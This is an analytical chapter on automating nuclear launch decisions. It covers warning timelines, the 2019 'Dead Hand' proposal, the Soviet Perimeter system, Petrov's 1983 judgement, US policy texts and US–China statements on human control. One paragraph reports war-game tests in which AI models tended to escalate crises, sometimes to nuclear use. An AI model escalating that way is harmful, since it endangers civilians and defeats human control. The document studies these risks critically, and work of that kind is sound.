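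People can start to treat a deadline set by a plan as unchangeable. During the Cold War, The New York Review of Books compared the superpowers' nuclear plans with the railway timetables that governments followed as they mobilised in 1914. The 1914 plans took two or three days to unfold, while a nuclear plan might take 20 minutes. The comparison is a fair warning about rigid plans, but a missile's flight time, unlike a timetable, is a physical fact that governments cannot change. They can, however, stop relying on weapons that an incoming missile would destroy.

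The third premise is that people face too many decisions or have too little time to make them. This is true of the 10,000 weapon assignments in the illustrative defence, and even more so of the 1.8 billion tests, but a president has only a few choices to make. People may still be too slow to make those choices well. Computers cannot remove every cause of the delay, because a radar cannot detect a warhead below its horizon and a sleeping president has to wake up.

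The fourth premise, that machines can make the decisions quickly and well enough, combines two claims, one about speed and one about quality. Computers were already fast enough for much of the tracking in the 1960s, though they performed less well when something broke. Safeguard's computer could switch to a spare part within about a second, but Davis and Couch wrote that its defence software then needed 10 to 20 seconds to restart, which could take up as much as two-thirds of a 30-second engagement.

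Thompson doubted that machines could judge an attack well enough at any speed. He thought it reckless to rely on an automatic expert system when the situation was too varied for designers to describe every case in advance and a mistake would be too serious for anyone to learn from it and correct the program. His example was a billing program that correctly subtracts what a customer has already paid for, then sends a bill for £0.00 because nobody had programmed it not to. The company can apologise and fix the program, but it would be too late to do that after a mistaken launch on warning.

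Thompson concluded that reliable automatic launch on warning would never be possible. "Never" is too strong, because he based his argument on the rule-writing methods of the 1980s, and newer systems learn from examples and may handle cases that nobody described. But his conditions are still a problem for these systems, because no country has examples of real nuclear attacks to train them on, and a mistake would still be irreversible.

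Recent war games give little reason for more confidence. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a reprint of a Politico feature, describes tests in which almost all the artificial intelligence models tended to escalate crises, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. Those results apply to the models and scenarios tested, and later models or a system built specially for nuclear command might behave differently. Anyone who proposed such a system would have to show that it did better.

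The conclusion that machines must make some of the decisions follows for certain defensive tasks but not for retaliation, because a government can also make its forces harder to destroy, get better information to the president, or authorise other people to act.

### When a person can stay in charge

Fast computing does not by itself require giving a machine authority to decide. Let T be the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when action would help. Let C be the time computers need to process the warning, and H the time people need to understand the result and decide. A person can make the decision if C + H is no greater than T.

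For an ICBM attack, the last useful moment to order a launch is about minute 23, and preparation takes at least 13 minutes. If computing took two of those 13 minutes, cutting that to almost nothing would give the president about 12 minutes to decide instead of 10. Faster computers would therefore make it easier to leave the decision with a person.

Shooting down a missile in its boost phase is different, because H alone may be greater than T. Even with an instant computer, there would not be enough time for a conference as long as the one in November 1979. The government would have to give permission in advance, let the machine fire without permission, intercept the missile later in its flight or give up the attempt.

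The phrase "billions of decisions" obscures the question of how much time humans have to decide. Humans can keep control of a system that performs an enormous number of computations if it finishes early enough, but they may not be able to if the machine has to act at once, even on a single decision.

### Whether faster machines give leaders more time

Supporters of military artificial intelligence often say that it will give people more time to think. DARPA's plan predicted that intelligent computers would increasingly free people "to define objectives and to render judgments". Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that artificial intelligence in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. According to Breaking Defense (2025), an advocate named Mineiro argued that the United States should use artificial intelligence to help with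 nuclear decisions, while the president's spoken orders would still pass through human officers.

These hopes are reasonable where slow analysis causes the delay. But, as with faster replanning, the president may not get the time saved. According to a World Economic Forum (2018) article on a RAND study, the researcher Edward Geist worries that artificial intelligence could make leaders afraid to hesitate.

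Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, described a related danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Financial firms use computers that trade in milliseconds because slower firms lose money, and interactions between these programs have sometimes caused sudden crashes. Scharre fears a "flash war" in which military systems react to each other too quickly for people to stop the escalation.

The comparison works best for weapons that must fire first, such as those of two fleets within range of each other. It is weaker for nuclear retaliation, because a submarine that fires six hours after an attack can still destroy its targets. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* reports a similar view, that greatly speeding up launch decisions may bring no significant advantage. The article objects that small battlefield nuclear weapons blur the difference between nuclear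 and conventional war. The objection is fair, since fast conventional fighting could push leaders towards a nuclear decision even if no machine could launch a nuclear weapon.

A president may also have less independence, even with more minutes to decide. Chatham House notes that people who use software to select military targets may lack the time and autonomy to assess its recommendations. Faster software helps only if people spend the extra minutes checking its work. If it produces three times as many reports, they could have less time for each.

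### Tasks that cannot wait for a person

The decision-speed argument is strongest for defence at close range. Gregory Rawlins's book *Moths to the Flame* describes the computerised guns that navies fitted to their ships as anti-ship missiles improved. These guns can fire automatically at anything that approaches the ship and looks like a missile. The crew may have only seconds, so waiting for an officer to approve each shot could lose the ship. The guns are also a counterexample to Thompson's claim that people used all complex computer systems only as advisers.

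Automation is easier to justify here because the deadline is set by physical limits and the gun has a narrow job. The captain decides beforehand whether to switch it on, and a mistaken burst can reach only a short distance. Such a burst can still kill people, so the captain has to consider whether friendly aircraft are nearby.

The case of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shows how much harder the problem becomes at longer range. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship's officers mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computers could track many targets and assign weapons to them. The captain could have given them complete control but had not, and the officers made the mistake themselves. They had heard that morning that Iranian fighters might attack, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors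 on another American warship the year before.

Automatic firing did not cause this mistake, and an automatic system might or might not have made it. But fast, long-range weapons had removed an older check. Rawlins writes that four decades earlier the Navy would have had to send up an aircraft to aim the missile, and its pilot might have seen that the target was an airliner.

How widely the case for automatic defence applies depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of acting on a real attack and L the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, so p must be greater than L ÷ (B + L).

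| Harm of a mistake compared with the benefit of acting | Chance that the alarm must be real |
|---|---|
| one hundredth | more than 1% |
| equal | more than 50% |
| 100 times | more than 99% |
| 1,000 times | more than 99.9% |

In the earlier example based on NORAD's alarms, an alarm that two independent sensors confirmed in an ordinary year had a 33 per cent chance of being real. That would be high enough for a defence that only wasted some interceptors when it was wrong. It would be far too low for launching ICBMs, because launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while launching on a real one would save some missiles. In a week of severe crisis, the chance rose to 99.6 per cent, which would justify a launch if the harm from a mistaken launch were 100 times the benefit of a correct one, but not if it were 1,000 times the benefit.

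Nobody can measure these harms and benefits precisely, and the 99.6 per cent figure holds only if the sensors are independent. A missile defence could also do much more harm than wasting interceptors if it hit a satellite or the other side mistook its shots for an attack. The case for automation therefore applies to some missile interceptors as well as a ship's guns, provided that people decide in advance when to switch them on and what they may hit. It does not apply to retaliation by forces that can survive an attack, because those forces can wait for a person to decide.

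## The 2019 proposal for automated American retaliation

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy proposed that the United States consider building an artificial intelligence system that could detect a nuclear attack, choose a response and order it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon leave a president too little time to do this. Adam Lowther directed research at an institute of Louisiana Tech University and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology, but they were giving their own views, not the government's. The proposal went beyond decision support to automated launch, which American officials had always avoided.

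### The weapons behind the argument

Lowther and McGiffin began with the familiar flight times of land-based and submarine-launched missiles. They thought American leaders could act within those times, but they expected newer weapons to shorten them until a president had "at most, six minutes to make a decision".

The six-minute figure comes from Rich Moore, a RAND engineer quoted in the proposal on hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. His figure is the time from launch to impact. Detection and the conference calls would take up part of it, so a president would have much less time to decide.

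At that speed and an altitude of 100,000 feet, a missile covers about 1.5 kilometres a second, or 540 kilometres in six minutes. A ship or submarine off the Atlantic coast could hit Washington in that time. The American silos closest to the sea, in Montana, are about 900 kilometres from the open Pacific, so a missile launched from there would take ten minutes to reach them. A missile with a six-minute flight therefore mainly threatens the president and the command posts near the coast.

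The other weapons on their list cause different problems.

| Weapon | Speed | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic cruise missile | about Mach 5 | flight time, if the launch is close |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle on an ICBM, such as Russia's Avangard | near Mach 20 | radar tracking time and knowledge of the target |
| Stealthy or low-flying cruise missile, such as Russia's Kh-102 | mostly below Mach 1 | warning, because radars may not see it |
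| Poseidon, a Russian underwater vehicle | far slower than a missile | warning |

A glide vehicle is no faster than an ordinary ICBM warhead, and satellites can still see the rocket that launches it. But it flies lower, so radars detect it later, and it can turn, so officers may not know its target until the last seconds. A stealthy cruise missile might fly for hours undetected. A faster decision program would not help against a missile that the sensors had missed, so better sensors would do more than automation against several of these weapons.

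Automation could help save the ICBMs only if the enemy's warheads took between about seven and 20 minutes to arrive. A Minuteman missile needs about seven minutes after a decision to reach high altitude, so if the warheads arrived sooner, even an instant decision would come too late. Warning and briefing a president take at least another 13 minutes, so a president would have some time to decide only if the warheads took more than 20 minutes. Submarine missiles have had flight times of 10 to 15 minutes for decades, so hypersonic weapons did not create this problem.

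### What the machine would do

Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how the United States should respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the matching response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. A human would still choose the response, but perhaps years earlier and for a hypothetical attack.

Elsewhere in the article, Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious. They wrote that artificial intelligence was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and choose a planned option, and that this might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". Their example was a DARPA research programme on recognising patterns in linked events, which was not a nuclear command system. They did not settle whether the machine should advise a person or make the decision itself.

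They also discussed three alternatives and found drawbacks in all of them, but did not reject any outright.

The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its new ICBMs on roads and railways instead of in silos. This would mean rewriting a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The country would also have to accept that a first strike might kill many Americans, including its leaders. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that such a force could still deter an attack.

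The 2019 proposal also discussed improving intelligence on enemy preparations and striking first when an attack seemed imminent. It called this "antithetical to American values" but possibly preferable to the destruction of American society. Finally, the United States could place cruise missiles close to Russia and China so that their leaders had equally little time to respond. According to the proposal, shared danger had led to negotiations before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and might do so again. One country's refusal to negotiate, however, could turn the policy into an arms race.

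The article's case against survivable forces is weak. Automated retaliation would not save the Americans whom a first strike would kill, because launching American missiles would not stop those already incoming. It could save some ICBMs and might destroy Russian weapons still on the ground. The article also omits the American missile submarines already at sea, which would not have to launch immediately. Its better argument is that surviving weapons are useless if nobody survives to command them, a problem the Soviet Union had built a machine to address.

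### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter was a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. It went on duty in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, described a sequence in which each condition had to hold before the next step:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, which gives advance permission to retaliate.
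2. Sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks its links to the General Staff. If they still work, it assumes that somebody there can make the decision.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

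Lowther and McGiffin, citing the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, wrote that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" after Soviet leaders gave the order. This fits Yarynich's account if the phrase describes the last step, when the missiles could respond to the command rockets without any action by their own crews.

In interviews after the Cold War, some former Soviet officials described a fully automatic system that would have launched the missiles without the officers in the bunker, while others said the military had considered such a system and rejected it. Hoffman's history and Yarynich's account are the most detailed public evidence, and both describe a system in which people carried out the final step. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described Perimeter as improved and still working, but little is known publicly about how it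 works today.

The officers may also have been less free to refuse than it sounds. They would have had permission to launch, signs of nuclear explosions and no contact with Moscow, and they had trained to fire in exactly that situation. But they could still have noticed something wrong that the sensors had not been built to detect.

Although the 2019 article borrowed the name "Dead Hand", its system would have done a different job.

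| | Perimeter, by Yarynich's account | Lowther and McGiffin's system |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | leaders dead or cut off | leaders alive but short of time |
| What sets it off | explosions at home and lost contact with leaders | missiles detected on their way |
| Time to act | as long as the command rockets and enough missiles survive | minutes |
| Choice of response | launch what survives | software picks from approved options |
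| Last human action | officers fire the command rockets | the president approves the options beforehand |

Perimeter could make it easier for a Soviet leader who doubted a warning to wait, because retaliation could follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. The American proposal required action before any explosion, so it depended on the warning being right. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would not have met Perimeter's conditions, because there were no explosions and the commands could still communicate.

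Perimeter could have registered a nuclear accident during a crisis, combined with a failure of communications, as a successful attack. It might also have ordered a massive strike while a surviving official was trying to arrange a ceasefire. To prepare for the loss of its leaders, the United States kept command posts in the air and, until 1991, had Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These missiles resembled Perimeter's command rockets, but human commanders had to order their launch.

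### The objections and the authors' answers

The proposal quickly attracted criticism. Field (2019) summed it up in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. This summary is blunt but fair to the passage in which the machine directs the response. O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The reply appeared on War on the Rocks, which had also published the proposal.

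A false warning is the most obvious danger. In November 1979 officers needed almost six minutes to conclude that an apparent mass attack was not real, which is as long as Moore's cruise missile would be in the air. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that any failure to detect or assess an attack was dangerous, but did not explain how their system would reject a false warning. The officers took up to a minute to compare NORAD's display with the satellite data. A computer would have done it in less than a second if its designers had included the comparison and kept the two sources separate.

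Sensors can also be deceived. An enemy would usually want to hide an attack rather than fake one, since a fake could provoke American retaliation. But a third country or a terrorist group might fake an attack in the hope of starting a war between two other countries. An enemy could also exploit a fixed rule for retaliation. If the machine ordered full retaliation only when it detected 20 or more warheads, an enemy who learned the number could send 19 at Washington. Keeping the number secret would make this harder, but it would also weaken the certainty of retaliation that the system is meant to create in the enemy's mind.

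Lowther and McGiffin quoted Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military technology, who suggested that machine learning could help protect command systems from cyberattacks. Such protection might keep intruders out of the network, but it would not stop an enemy from fooling an uncompromised sensor with a decoy.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged the lack of precedent, comparing nuclear war with the board game Go, which AlphaGo Zero mastered by playing against itself. In three days of training it played almost five million games, each with exact rules and a clear winner. Nobody can practise nuclear war this way, so they preferred a narrow system, with limited analysis and criteria set by programmers, to a general one that learned for itself.

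A narrow system would be easier to build and inspect, but it would have the same difficulty with unforeseen situations as the expert systems of the 1980s.

The authors' most general reply was that artificial intelligence "is no panacea" but that every other option was risky too. Critics do have to compare the proposal with the alternatives, but that comparison depends on how likely the system would be to launch by mistake, which the authors did not estimate. They also wrote that Russia and China did not share American moral scruples, but even if that were true, it would not make an American machine better at telling a real attack from a false one.

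### What Petrov's judgement can show

Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the warning of September 1983 to be false, based his judgment partly on the small number of missiles it reported. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radars found no missiles. As duty officer he had to tell his superiors whether he thought the attack was real, and he later said he had not been certain.

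The case is strong evidence that a person can use knowledge outside the sensor data to reject a warning. The satellites' computer rated the warning highly reliable, so a machine that launched on any report of five missiles rated reliable would have started a nuclear war.

But Petrov's main argument was simple enough to program. A rule to ignore fewer than, for example, 50 missiles would have produced the same answer in 1983. The rule might fail another time, since a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and Petrov could have been wrong for the same reason. Unlike a fixed rule, though, he could weigh this possibility against the political situation that night and his doubts about the satellites.

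The case is also weak evidence of how often officers would judge correctly. Even if only one officer in 20 would have done so, there was a 5 per cent chance that such an officer would be on duty. Petrov thought his training as an engineer mattered, and that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, might have passed the warning on as genuine.

It is also uncertain what would have happened if he had. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors would have had to accept the warning, reach the Soviet leadership and get a decision. The popular claim that he single-handedly saved the world assumes that none of them would have noticed the mistake.

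Officers also judged the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 correctly, which adds to the evidence for human judgement from Petrov's case. But all of these warnings were false. Nobody has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack, so there is no evidence of how often people would wrongly dismiss one.

### American policy and its legal force

American policy on keeping a human in the loop rests on several texts, and none of them is a detailed legal ban on automated launch. The most important are these:

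| Text | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | executive policy, which a later president can replace |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | political commitment, not a treaty |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | a statement of policy in an enacted law |
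| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | oral, as a US official described it |

The review's promise covers the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". It has the widest scope of the four because it also covers actions that inform a decision.

Congress passed Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of laws on artificial intelligence, gives the section's heading as "Sense of Congress", a label for nonbinding opinions. But the section also declares a U.S. policy. Its safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

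That wording conflicts with the 2019 proposal, in which a machine could carry out a president's earlier decision without further human action. But the wording uses "should not" instead of "shall not" and sets no penalty. It also calls for human action only in carrying out a decision, so a program that misjudged a radar signal and misinformed the president could still fully comply.

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, calls it the country's first policy on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, overlooking the 2022 review. Encode also says that the section keeps final authorisation firmly under human control, but the wording provides a weaker guarantee.

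In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a tougher bill, which would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass. A spending ban would have been easier to enforce because officials cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has forbidden them to use. LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, lists five notable provisions in its account of the defence act for 2026, including a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none deals specifically with nuclear command.

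### The agreements with China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement in Lima in November 2024. It was the first time the United States and China had jointly endorsed human control over nuclear use, but they did not define "human control" or agree on how to check it. The statement also left both countries free to use artificial intelligence in warning systems and in the advice leaders receive.

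In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' accounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The Chinese government said that artificial intelligence "must be kept under human control", while the American government described an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

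According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the United States and China also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the testing of advanced models, human judgement over the technology and alerts about serious incidents. None of these descriptions mentions nuclear command. The alerts could still cover a serious incident involving it, but this is an interpretation and not an announced part of the agreement.

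Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to ensure that artificial intelligence "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

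Bessent's wording would cover a nuclear strike, since that is a major military operation, but it sets a weaker requirement than the 2024 statement did. Even Lowther and McGiffin's system might meet it, because a president who approved a list of automatic responses years earlier would have been "involved" in the launch, though hardly in control of the decision.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposed remedy for this kind of vagueness. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the phrase for different amounts of automation. He also wants explicit rules against artificial intelligence deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues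 that only humans should be able to start a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command. Jiang and Sisson are taking part in an unofficial dialogue, and neither government has endorsed their proposals.

Also on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that their declaration gave no deadline or format and mentioned cooperation on artificial intelligence separately. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, had expired in February. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on artificial intelligence in nuclear systems than on other nuclear issues. Human control is a promising place to start because the governments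 already say they want it, but checking another country's software would be much harder than counting its missiles.

### What commanders want from artificial intelligence

Strategic Command and Air Force officers now describe artificial intelligence mainly as a way to sort warning data and route messages. General Cotton said in 2024 that it should improve decisions but must never make them. This role is far more limited than the automated retaliation proposed in 2019, though both ideas respond to the short time available to decide.

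Sorting warning data means finding the few important signals among many. A program might compare a new infrared signal with those from earlier rocket launches, check which radars should be able to detect the object, and alert an officer to any contradiction. This could save time before the president joins the call. It could also do harm if the program gave a real signal a low priority or overstated the certainty of a doubtful one.

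Routing means finding a working path for a message when an attack has damaged part of the network. If a satellite link failed, a program could try another satellite, a radio station or an aircraft without waiting for a technician. The order would not change, and crews would still check its codes. A routing mistake could delay an order, unlike a sorting mistake, which could help to cause one. Commanders could test routing software by cutting links during an exercise and checking whether the message arrived.

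These uses are consistent with Section 1638, which Encode reads as permitting artificial intelligence in early warning and strategic communications. They are harder to reconcile with the 2022 review if the software works without supervision, because sorting warning data is part of "informing" a president.

### Relying too much on the machine

In 2025 and 2026 supporters argued that such software would give leaders more time to think, while critics feared that it would give leaders unjustified confidence. The critics worried that an officer might formally approve a recommendation without really examining it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits. He said China's armed forces wanted to use artificial intelligence to decide faster than their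 opponents, which would add to that pressure. Liao acknowledged that there were still few concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or prolong a war.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board later reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have little time to question it, but most aircraft in the sky were friendly.

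People can also trust a computer too little. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending. Trusting the computers more would have helped them. The right amount of trust depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the people using it can tell when it is.

Better software might not make the whole system safer. Suppose a warning program wrongly reports an attack once every ten years, and officers who check the original data catch 99 per cent of these false alarms. A replacement program produces a fifth as many, but officers come to trust it and catch only half, so ten times as many false alarms go uncaught.

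| | Mistakes by the program | Caught by officers | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | one in 10 years | 99% | one in 1,000 years |
| New program | one in 50 years | 50% | one in 100 years |

The new program is five times as reliable, but ten times as many false warnings reach the president because officers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If they still caught 99 per cent, only one false warning would get through every 5,000 years. The benefit of the new program therefore also depends on the officers, and testing the program alone would not reveal the problem.

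Officers could stay alert by practising on false reports that instructors planted in exercises, and by judging the sensor data themselves before they saw the program's conclusion. Both precautions would take some of the time the software saved. The planted reports would also have to run on equipment separate from the live network, to avoid a repeat of NORAD's false alarm of November 1979.
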